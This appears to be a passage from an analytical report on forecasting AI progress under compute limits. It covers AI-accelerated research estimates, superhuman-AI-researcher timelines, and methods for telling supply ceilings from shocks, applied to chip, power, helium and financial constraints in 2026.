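Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative about the 80% figure, saying that it could help other developers. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore a good reason to reject a model that omits research labour, but a weaker reason to accept any particular estimate of how much AI contributes.

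### Did experiments need more compute too?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if compute has kept growing at the same rate. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth in effective compute, they have to advance three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times.

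The halving rule no longer holds if effective research labour grows tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula with labour, the time horizon would then grow about 14% faster than before, even with compute growth cut in half. Labour would have to keep growing tenfold every year, since a single tenfold gain would not have the same lasting effect. Cotra similarly argues that because ideas get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

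AI assistance can also increase the demand for compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses this formula for software progress, which Ryan Greenblatt had proposed:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company also quadruples their compute, progress becomes four times as fast. On a log scale, AI contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

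If researchers become four times as productive but a shortage keeps the compute for their experiments from growing, progress speeds up by a factor of only about 2.1 (4^0.55). The rest of the possible gain is delayed until more chips are available. One of the Anthropic researchers Tadepalli quotes says that the work is now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by writing code.

Tadepalli divides the credit by assuming that each extra unit of compute costs the company the same as the last. In practice, the company has to buy more chips for experiments or divert them from training and serving customers. He calculates that AI's share of the credit would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. That is a steep increase, but CNAS found that chips were the most common constraint on AI companies in 2026, so the cost was probably rising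 somewhat. AI's true share may therefore lie between 44% and 80%.

The effects of compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. Epoch AI warns that estimates of algorithmic progress rest on little data, and that changing some statistical assumptions could alter them by almost a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from a few methods that work better at larger scale. If so, developers who couldn't train at larger scale would get less from those methods. A shortage would then slow progress more than either formula implies, because in both formulas gains from algorithms are equally useful at any scale.

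### The November forecasts

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They calculated that AI assistance alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is consistent with taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. All six now expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

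They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's help with software research, per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, extended | Late 2027 |
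| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, extended | Mid-2028 |

The date in the top row gets later if the simulations also have to match a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, because many of the simulations that reach a 1.7-fold effect by November were accelerating even faster.

Most of these methods extend a recent trend, so they include a shortage only to the extent that it was already slowing progress in 2026, and they don't allow for a new limit in 2027. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the following year, which supports leaving out a new limit. But as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check which resources it covered or how close each one was to its limit.

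The model did not predict the acceleration. If the new forecast is correct, the old one was years too late, even though its compute series may have been about right. Modelling power or chips more carefully would not have fixed that error, and forecasts of delay could be wrong for the same reason.

### Which comes first, the milestone or the ceiling?

A ceiling delays a milestone only if it starts to limit growth before AI reaches that milestone. Suppose capability growth halves at the start of 2028. The table compares a permanent slowdown with one that lasts three years. "Full catch-up" means that capability returns to its old trend as soon as the shortage ends.

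| Due on the old trend | Permanent slowdown | Three years, no catch-up | Three years, full catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| Mid-2028 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Start of 2030 | 2 years | 18 months | 1 year |
| Start of 2032 | 4 years | 18 months | No delay |

How long the shortage lasts and whether compute later catches up don't affect a milestone due in mid-2028, because AI reaches it before the shortage ends. For a milestone due in 2032, the delay ranges from zero to four years, depending on both. Assumptions about recovery therefore matter most for milestones due several years after the ceiling takes effect.

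Lifland's median in December 2025 was mid-2032, late enough that nearly every limit on compute could have mattered. The slowdown in OpenAI's projected spending starts around 2028. Power for the largest training run falls short in 2031 on Epoch AI's central figures from 2024. Because repeating text works well, a data shortage might not halve the growth in value from training until about 2029. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, these limits come too late to delay it, although they could still affect how quickly AI improves afterwards. The chip shortage, however, has already begun, and the recent pace of progress includes its effects.

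Faster AI progress can also make companies reach the limits of compute supply sooner, which a fixed compute series can't represent. Epoch AI expects the world's production of computing power to limit the leading companies more directly within a few years, which could slow growth in both capabilities and revenue. At the growth rates in its illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic would need all of the world's AI compute by mid-2031. If more productive researchers led the two companies to expand sixfold a year instead of fourfold, they would need all of it by the spring of 2028.

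That date is later than most of the November forecasts for the superhuman AI researcher, but earlier than the latest one, mid-2028. Demand from other users would make the ceiling bind somewhat sooner. The shortage might therefore not affect a forecast of 2027, but a delay of only a year from any other cause would push the milestone past the start of the shortage.

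## Can the record tell a shock from a ceiling?

How long a shortage will delay AI depends partly on its cause, which a chart of compute can't show. Growth slows in much the same way when a war closes a shipping route as when chip factories sell out. A forecaster can separate the two by asking whether the shortage would have happened if demand had been lower. If not, the cause is a ceiling; otherwise, it is an outside event, which can reasonably be modelled as a shock.

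### The demand test

Suppose factories can make 10 million AI chips a year. Developers ordered 6 million last year and order 12 million this year, so they are 2 million short. With last year's orders they would have had chips to spare, so the cause is a ceiling. Suppose instead that they order only 9 million this year, but an earthquake cuts output to 5 million. They are 4 million short, and they would have been short even with last year's orders, so the earthquake is a shock.

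The forecaster has to decide how much lower to set demand, because low enough demand would prevent any shortage. The previous year's demand is a sensible choice for testing whether growth caused the shortage. Many real shortages come from both a shock and a ceiling. If an earthquake cuts output from 10 million to 9 million when orders are 12 million, developers go 3 million short, 2 million because of the ceiling and 1 million because of the earthquake.

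Nobody can rerun a year with lower demand, so forecasters need indirect signs. One is that factories had spare capacity shortly before the shortage and have lost no capacity since. Prices help rule out another explanation, that developers wanted less compute. If growth slows while the price of computing rises, supply is probably short. If both fall, demand has probably weakened.

### A straight line through a bend

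A fitted trend can hide a ceiling. Suppose compute doubles every year for five years, reaches a ceiling, and then grows 1.3-fold a year for three years. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the nine yearly figures gives steady growth of about 1.7-fold a year, although compute did not grow at that rate in any of those years. The line still accounts for 97% of the variation, and every figure is within a factor of 1.6 of it, a small gap compared with the scatter among real AI models.

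The error becomes obvious once the forecaster extends the line by another three years, to year 11:

| What happens after year 8 | Compute in year 11 (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|
| The ceiling keeps rising 1.3-fold a year | 154 |
| Compute follows the fitted line | 562 |
| The ceiling lifts and compute catches up fully | 2,048 |

The fitted line is 3.6 times too high if the ceiling stays and 3.6 times too low if it lifts.

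A forecaster needs data from both slack years and shortage years, and needs to know which are which, because slack years don't show where the ceiling is and shortage years don't show how high demand was.

### Comparing years with and without a shortage

The economist Mavroeidis, whose model splits a variable at its limit, argues that the interest-rate floor helps researchers measure how interest rates affect the economy. Normally the central bank and the economy react to each other, so it is hard to separate the two effects. If the economy responds differently to the same kind of disturbance at the floor, the difference must come from the rate cuts the bank could not make.

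The same reasoning works for chips. Suppose a popular new product brings AI companies an extra $1 billion. When chips are plentiful, the companies spend all their extra revenue on chips, and each dollar of chips brings in another 50 cents of revenue. Revenue ends up $2 billion higher. In a shortage they can't buy the extra chips, so revenue rises by only $1 billion. Comparing the two cases shows that when chips are plentiful, half of the increase comes from buying more of them.

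The comparison is less informative if companies can work around the shortage, for example by running older chips for longer. If such workarounds replace some of the missing chips, the comparison gives only a range for the effect. If they replace all of them, revenue responds the same way in both periods, and the comparison shows only that the ceiling did little harm.

Shortage years are also not a random sample. A hit product can cause a shortage, so those years differ from others in more than chip supply. Mavroeidis therefore models the switch into the shortage rather than treating it as random.

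Leaving out the shortage years doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose chip demand averages ten times revenue, chance adds or subtracts 20, and the ceiling is 105.

- When revenue is 8, demand is 60 or 100. Both are below the ceiling, and they average 80.
- When revenue is 10, demand is 80 or 120. The 120 exceeds the ceiling, so a forecaster who drops shortage years keeps only the 80.

Revenue seems to have no effect on demand. If the forecaster keeps the shortage years and uses actual sales, the average at the higher revenue is 92.5, still below the true figure of 100. Either way, the forecaster underestimates how much demand responds to revenue.

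*Cointegration with Occasionally Binding Constraints* (Duffy, Mavroeidis and Wycherley, 2022) extends the analysis to series that wander without returning to a fixed trend. Such series are cointegrated if they move together in the long run, as spending on chips and on power might. A limit on one series can change both how it wanders and how it relates to the others.

Duffy and colleagues describe several kinds of long-run trend. In a censored trend, the hidden part keeps moving while the visible part stays at the limit. In a regulated trend, no lasting excess builds up behind the limit, so the series can leave the limit as soon as conditions change. In a kinked trend, the series moves by different amounts on the two sides of the limit.

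For compute, the difference between censored and regulated trends is whether unmet orders wait. In this example the ceiling is 100 and demand starts at 95:

| Year | Change in demand | Use if unmet orders wait | Use if unmet orders lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | +10 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | −10 | 100 | 90 |
| 4 | −5 | 100 | 85 |

The first two years can't show which version is right. The difference appears when demand weakens, because a real backlog keeps use at the ceiling for a while. A downturn would therefore be a good test of how many of today's unfilled chip orders are real.

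Researchers often model the yearly changes in wandering series instead of the series themselves, but this discards the long-run relationship between them. Duffy and colleagues add that this method doesn't work in the usual way when there is a limit. They also say that a long-run relationship that changes at the limit is further evidence of what the limit does.

AI has only about four years of reported shortages, compared with decades of data for interest rates, and the scarce input changed during those four years. That is too little to estimate such a model with any confidence, but the same comparisons are still useful for interpreting the record.

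### The slowdown around 2018

The longest record of AI compute shows one possible slowdown, in 2018. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI examined frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. A single trend fitted from 2010 showed compute growing 5.3-fold a year. A trend with a break in 2018 fitted better, but the size of the slowdown depended on two unusual models and on the kind of break assumed.

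The two models are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, systems for playing the board game Go. Their developer spent most of their training compute on simulated games, and they were far larger than other models of their time. These are the estimates of yearly growth after the break:

| Kind of break | With the AlphaGo models | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Change of slope | 3.3-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Change of slope and a jump in level | 4.4-fold | 4.8-fold |

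Over ten years, growth of 4.8-fold a year gives about 40 times as much compute as growth of 3.3-fold. The version with a jump fits best when the AlphaGo models are included, but the simple change of slope fits slightly better when they are left out. Epoch AI prefers the change of slope and its figure of 4.2-fold, but says it is not confident in the interpretation. It also chose the break date by searching for the best fit, which makes a break easier to find, as Christiano showed for economic output. The wider set of notable models shows no clear break.

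Epoch AI suggests that AI developers had a "compute overhang" before 2018, meaning that they ran small experiments while much more computing power was available, so they could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed. If that is right, the slowdown passes the demand test for a ceiling, because developers would not have run out of easily available hardware if they had wanted less compute. But Epoch AI offers this only as a plausible explanation, and growth would have slowed in the same way if developers had lost some of their enthusiasm.

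Language models are a clearer case, because the limit can be identified separately from the slowdown. Growth in the ten largest language models also slowed, to about 5-fold a year, around mid-2020. They had been growing quickly from a low base and had just caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. After that, they could grow only as fast as the frontier.

A forecast that missed the bend would have been much too high. Epoch AI calculates that the training compute of frontier models grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020. Extending that rate from GPT-3, the largest model at the time, would have overestimated the compute used for Google's Gemini Ultra of December 2023 by a factor of about five. Assuming 4-fold growth a year would have come within about 20% of Epoch AI's estimate for that model.

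### Packaging, power, then chips and memory

From 2023 onwards, companies and analysts reported shortages as they happened. CNAS describes packaging as scarce in 2023, power in 2024 and 2025, and chips and memory in 2026, but this sequence rests largely on public statements by AI companies and their suppliers. Both can benefit from reporting shortages. An AI company can blame slow growth on a shortage rather than on itself, and a supplier with a waiting list can charge more, so prices and factory records are better evidence.

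Packaging is a fairly clear ceiling, because it ran short when demand for AI chips surged after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Even after capacity expanded, CNAS reports, packaging led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million.

The evidence on power is more mixed. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Chips also get 40% more efficient each year, so computing power at the largest site can grow 3.2-fold a year, close to the rate Epoch AI measured directly. So if power was holding developers back, the ceiling was still rising quickly. The growth figures can't show how much faster developers would have built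 with unlimited power.

Companies also reached different limits at different times. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. A model with a single ceiling for the whole industry averages over these differences.

The evidence is strongest for the chip shortage of 2026. According to CNAS, in early 2025 TSMC was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre production capacity, which makes the kind of chips in the newest AI systems. By late 2025 it was using close to 100% and sometimes more, partly by delaying maintenance. TSMC had not lost any factories, so the shortage came from growth in demand.

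Prices also support this view. The cost of computing normally falls as better chips arrive, but CNAS cites data from two research firms showing that the H100, a chip from 2023, costs more to rent in 2026 than it did several years earlier. Some standard memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

AI companies previously got more chips by outbidding phone makers for space in existing factories. This works only while AI takes a small share of production. In 2025 the largest AI chip designers used about 12% of advanced logic dies, so even taking every other customer's share would have raised their supply only about eightfold. Memory makers were losing money when they cut investment in 2023 and 2024, so low demand in those years helped cause the later shortage, which a demand test for 2026 alone would not capture.

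The expected end of the shortage has also moved later. In April 2026 TSMC's chief executive said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to the Korean news report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). TSMC said it had allowed for data centres' power supplies and its customers' finances, and still found more demand than it could meet. But its chairman says in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) that the gap is still large and that he can't tell whether it will widen or narrow, because TSMC is expanding while customers keep raising their orders.

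TSMC has an interest in describing demand as strong, particularly in a month when chip shares were falling. Its investment is more convincing evidence than its statements, because it would lose billions of dollars on factories nobody needed.

### How much of the demand is real?

The demand test depends on an accurate estimate of demand, and shortages make demand harder to measure. Chip makers overbuilt after the pandemic partly because customers had ordered the same chips twice to make sure they got some. A forecaster who adds up order books in 2026 could also mistake duplicate orders for real demand.

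The record on power has a similar problem. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, notes that an announced data centre is only a claim on power, land, equipment and political permission, and has not yet used any electricity. Developers may also apply for several sites and build on one. Announcements are useful evidence of where developers want to expand, but a forecaster who treats them all as latent demand will overestimate how soon and how severely a power ceiling limits growth.

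Construction is better evidence than announcements, but experts who follow it closely still disagree about how much capacity will be added the following year. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) defends a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the world will add at least 43 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity in 2027, and gives a headline figure of 50 GW. The investor Brad Gerstner had called the forecast too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW.

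Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reply that 40 sites in advanced construction will deliver more than 24 GW in 2027, and that hundreds of other sites are at a similar stage. If those 40 finish on time, they alone will account for almost all the capacity Gerstner guessed. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind this claim, so it is an interested party, but it has counted actual buildings, while Gerstner says he relied on a hunch.

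Delays could close much of the gap. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) quotes Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who expects 50 to 60% of data centre projects to take longer than their developers plan. If half of a planned 50 GW slipped into 2028, the total for 2027 would be 25 GW. But SemiAnalysis says it has already allowed for delays, and late projects from 2026 would add to the 2027 total. Marsh also sells insurance to such projects, which gives it some interest in emphasising the risks.

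The total for 2027 won't settle why growth was fast or slow. What companies leave unused will say more:

| Cause of slow growth in 2027 | Rent for running chips | What stands idle |
|---|---|---|
| Too little power or too few sites | Rises | Chips waiting for a data centre |
| Too few chips | Rises | Data centres waiting for chips |
| Weak demand | Falls | Chips and data centres |

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and logic chips may replace data centres and power as the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. CNAS says chips had already become the tightest constraint in 2026. The two may differ partly because they measure different things, since a company can be short of power at its current sites while already lacking chips for the next ones.

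### Did the ceilings move?

A shortage gives suppliers a reason to expand, and by late 2026 they were doing so. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It announced another $100 billion for Arizona and said it was building 13 factories in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging. In October, it added a 3-nanometre factory that should start production in the first half of 2028 and brought its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026).

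Most of this will arrive too late for 2026 and much of 2027. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting equipment from older 5-nanometre production to 3-nanometre, which is faster than building new plants but takes capacity away from other chips. The chip ceiling therefore responds to demand, but slowly. TSMC says that developing a new generation of chips and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years, and its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year.

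Power supply responded faster, because developers found a way to bypass the grid. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the American grid is gaining only about 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can count on at peak demand. New gas power stations take at least four years, because turbines and transformers now have lead times of three to four years, at least twice the usual. A utility may promise a developer 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029.

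Many developers therefore plan to generate electricity on site, usually from gas. They can use engines and fuel cells, which are quicker to get than large turbines. Some AI companies also accept more interruptions than data centres traditionally did, so they need less of the costly backup equipment. Meta aims to run many of its own AI data centres 99% of the time, without backup generators. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. This forecast also comes from a product that SemiAnalysis sells.

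The International Energy Agency has less of a stake in the answer and is more cautious. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* confirms that slow grid connections are pushing developers towards on-site gas, mostly in the United States. But the agency's satellite tracking shows that many projects are still at an early stage. AI data centres can change their power use suddenly and by large amounts, which is hard for gas plants to match, so many sites will need batteries too.

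Supply contracts are weaker evidence that the ceiling has moved. According to the IEA, technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and conditional agreements for small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. A contract can help pay for a new power station, but some of these reactors may never be built. Still, buyers were willing to commit to power years in advance, which is hard to explain if they expected no shortage.

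The popular argument that the grid's slow growth sets a ceiling usually rests on a misleading comparison of growth rates. Arshad cites the insurance broker Howden, which calculates that power to data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000 and the American grid only 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of the grid's capacity in 2025, so 19% growth uses up about another 1% of that capacity a year, less than the 2% the grid adds. If nobody else needed more power, the growth in data centres' use would not overtake the growth in supply until around 2030.

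In practice other users need more power too, and data centres cluster in places such as northern Virginia, so local shortages come much earlier. Howden, which also sells insurance, calculates that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid by 2030 to keep their share at 5%, and considers that unlikely.

A forecaster who capped data centres' power at what the grid could deliver would have missed most on-site generation. The grid shortage was a ceiling by the demand test, but it limited only grid power, and developers were willing to pay for on-site generation instead. They have no similar alternative for chips, because few companies can make them and a new factory takes years to build.

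### The helium disruption

At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. This cut off Qatar's exports of helium, a gas that chip factories use to cool silicon wafers. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) puts the loss at about 30% of the world's supply. The shortage continued seven months after the war began, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026).

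The war would have cut off the helium regardless of demand for AI chips, so it is a shock by the demand test. Taiwan looked badly exposed. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare gas imports, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

In April, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) nevertheless argued that the disruption was unlikely to interrupt AI chip production. One estimate it cites is that chip factories use about 24% of the world's helium. They could meet their needs with about a third of the supply that remained after the loss if they outbid other users, and AI chips are profitable enough for them to do so. Chipmakers could also afford higher electricity prices. Natural gas prices had risen about 70% in Asia and Europe, but electricity had cost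 TSMC less than 3% of its revenue in 2024.

Chipmakers also had time to adjust. In Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's lists stored helium, long-term contracts and recycling as buffers. Wang's *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (2026) reports from customs data that by July the United States had become the leading source of helium and other rare gases for all three.

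The outcome so far supports Epoch AI. An expert told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any plant shutting down, although one American chipmaker said that a supplier had restricted deliveries to it. Early in the war, the memory maker SK Hynix said there was almost no chance it would be affected, but it had a motive to reassure customers and investors. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41% higher in dollars than a year earlier. Revenue includes price rises, so it doesn't measure output exactly, but a large drop in production would probably still show in the figures.

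A forecast that included a 30% shock to chip production would have been badly wrong. The war lowered the ceiling on helium supply, but that ceiling does not appear to have limited the chipmakers that could pay. Memory chips were already scarce, though, and Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* warned that a lack of helium could make that shortage worse.

### The November sell-off

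On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%. That left it almost 12% below its 6 October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and investors feared this would slow data centre construction. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, also mentions higher interest rates, harder borrowing and doubts about the returns on AI spending.

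The sell-off is harder to classify than the helium disruption. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links it to votes against data centres two days earlier, and Arshad counts rejections in 40 of 41 local ballots. The votes resemble a shock because an election result comes from outside the AI industry, and most voters were also considering other issues. But local resistance depends on how much companies want to build, and with fewer projects, fewer communities would have voted on one. Permission to build may therefore be a ceiling that falls as construction increases, which neither a fixed cap nor a shock of a chosen size would represent well.

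Money could also be a ceiling. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the building programme to need so much capital that it raises interest rates, in which case some of the financial pressure comes from demand for AI itself. A rise in rates for other reasons, such as general inflation, would be an outside shock.

Falling share prices affect compute only if companies then build less, and the largest companies can pay for much of their construction from profits. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet fell by about 2% that day, while shares in CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI computing, fell 12%. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high. A funding squeeze would probably affect companies like CoreWeave first.

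Any effect on construction would also take time to appear, since most sites due in 2027 are already under way. UBS analysts estimated in The Korea Times that possible construction pauses put at risk around 30% of the capacity America expects to add in 2028. If that capacity doesn't arrive, rents could help show why. They should rise if developers had the money but could not get permits, and fall if customers or investors had lost interest. If both happened at once, rents might hardly move, and the forecaster would have to look for cancelled orders and unused chips.
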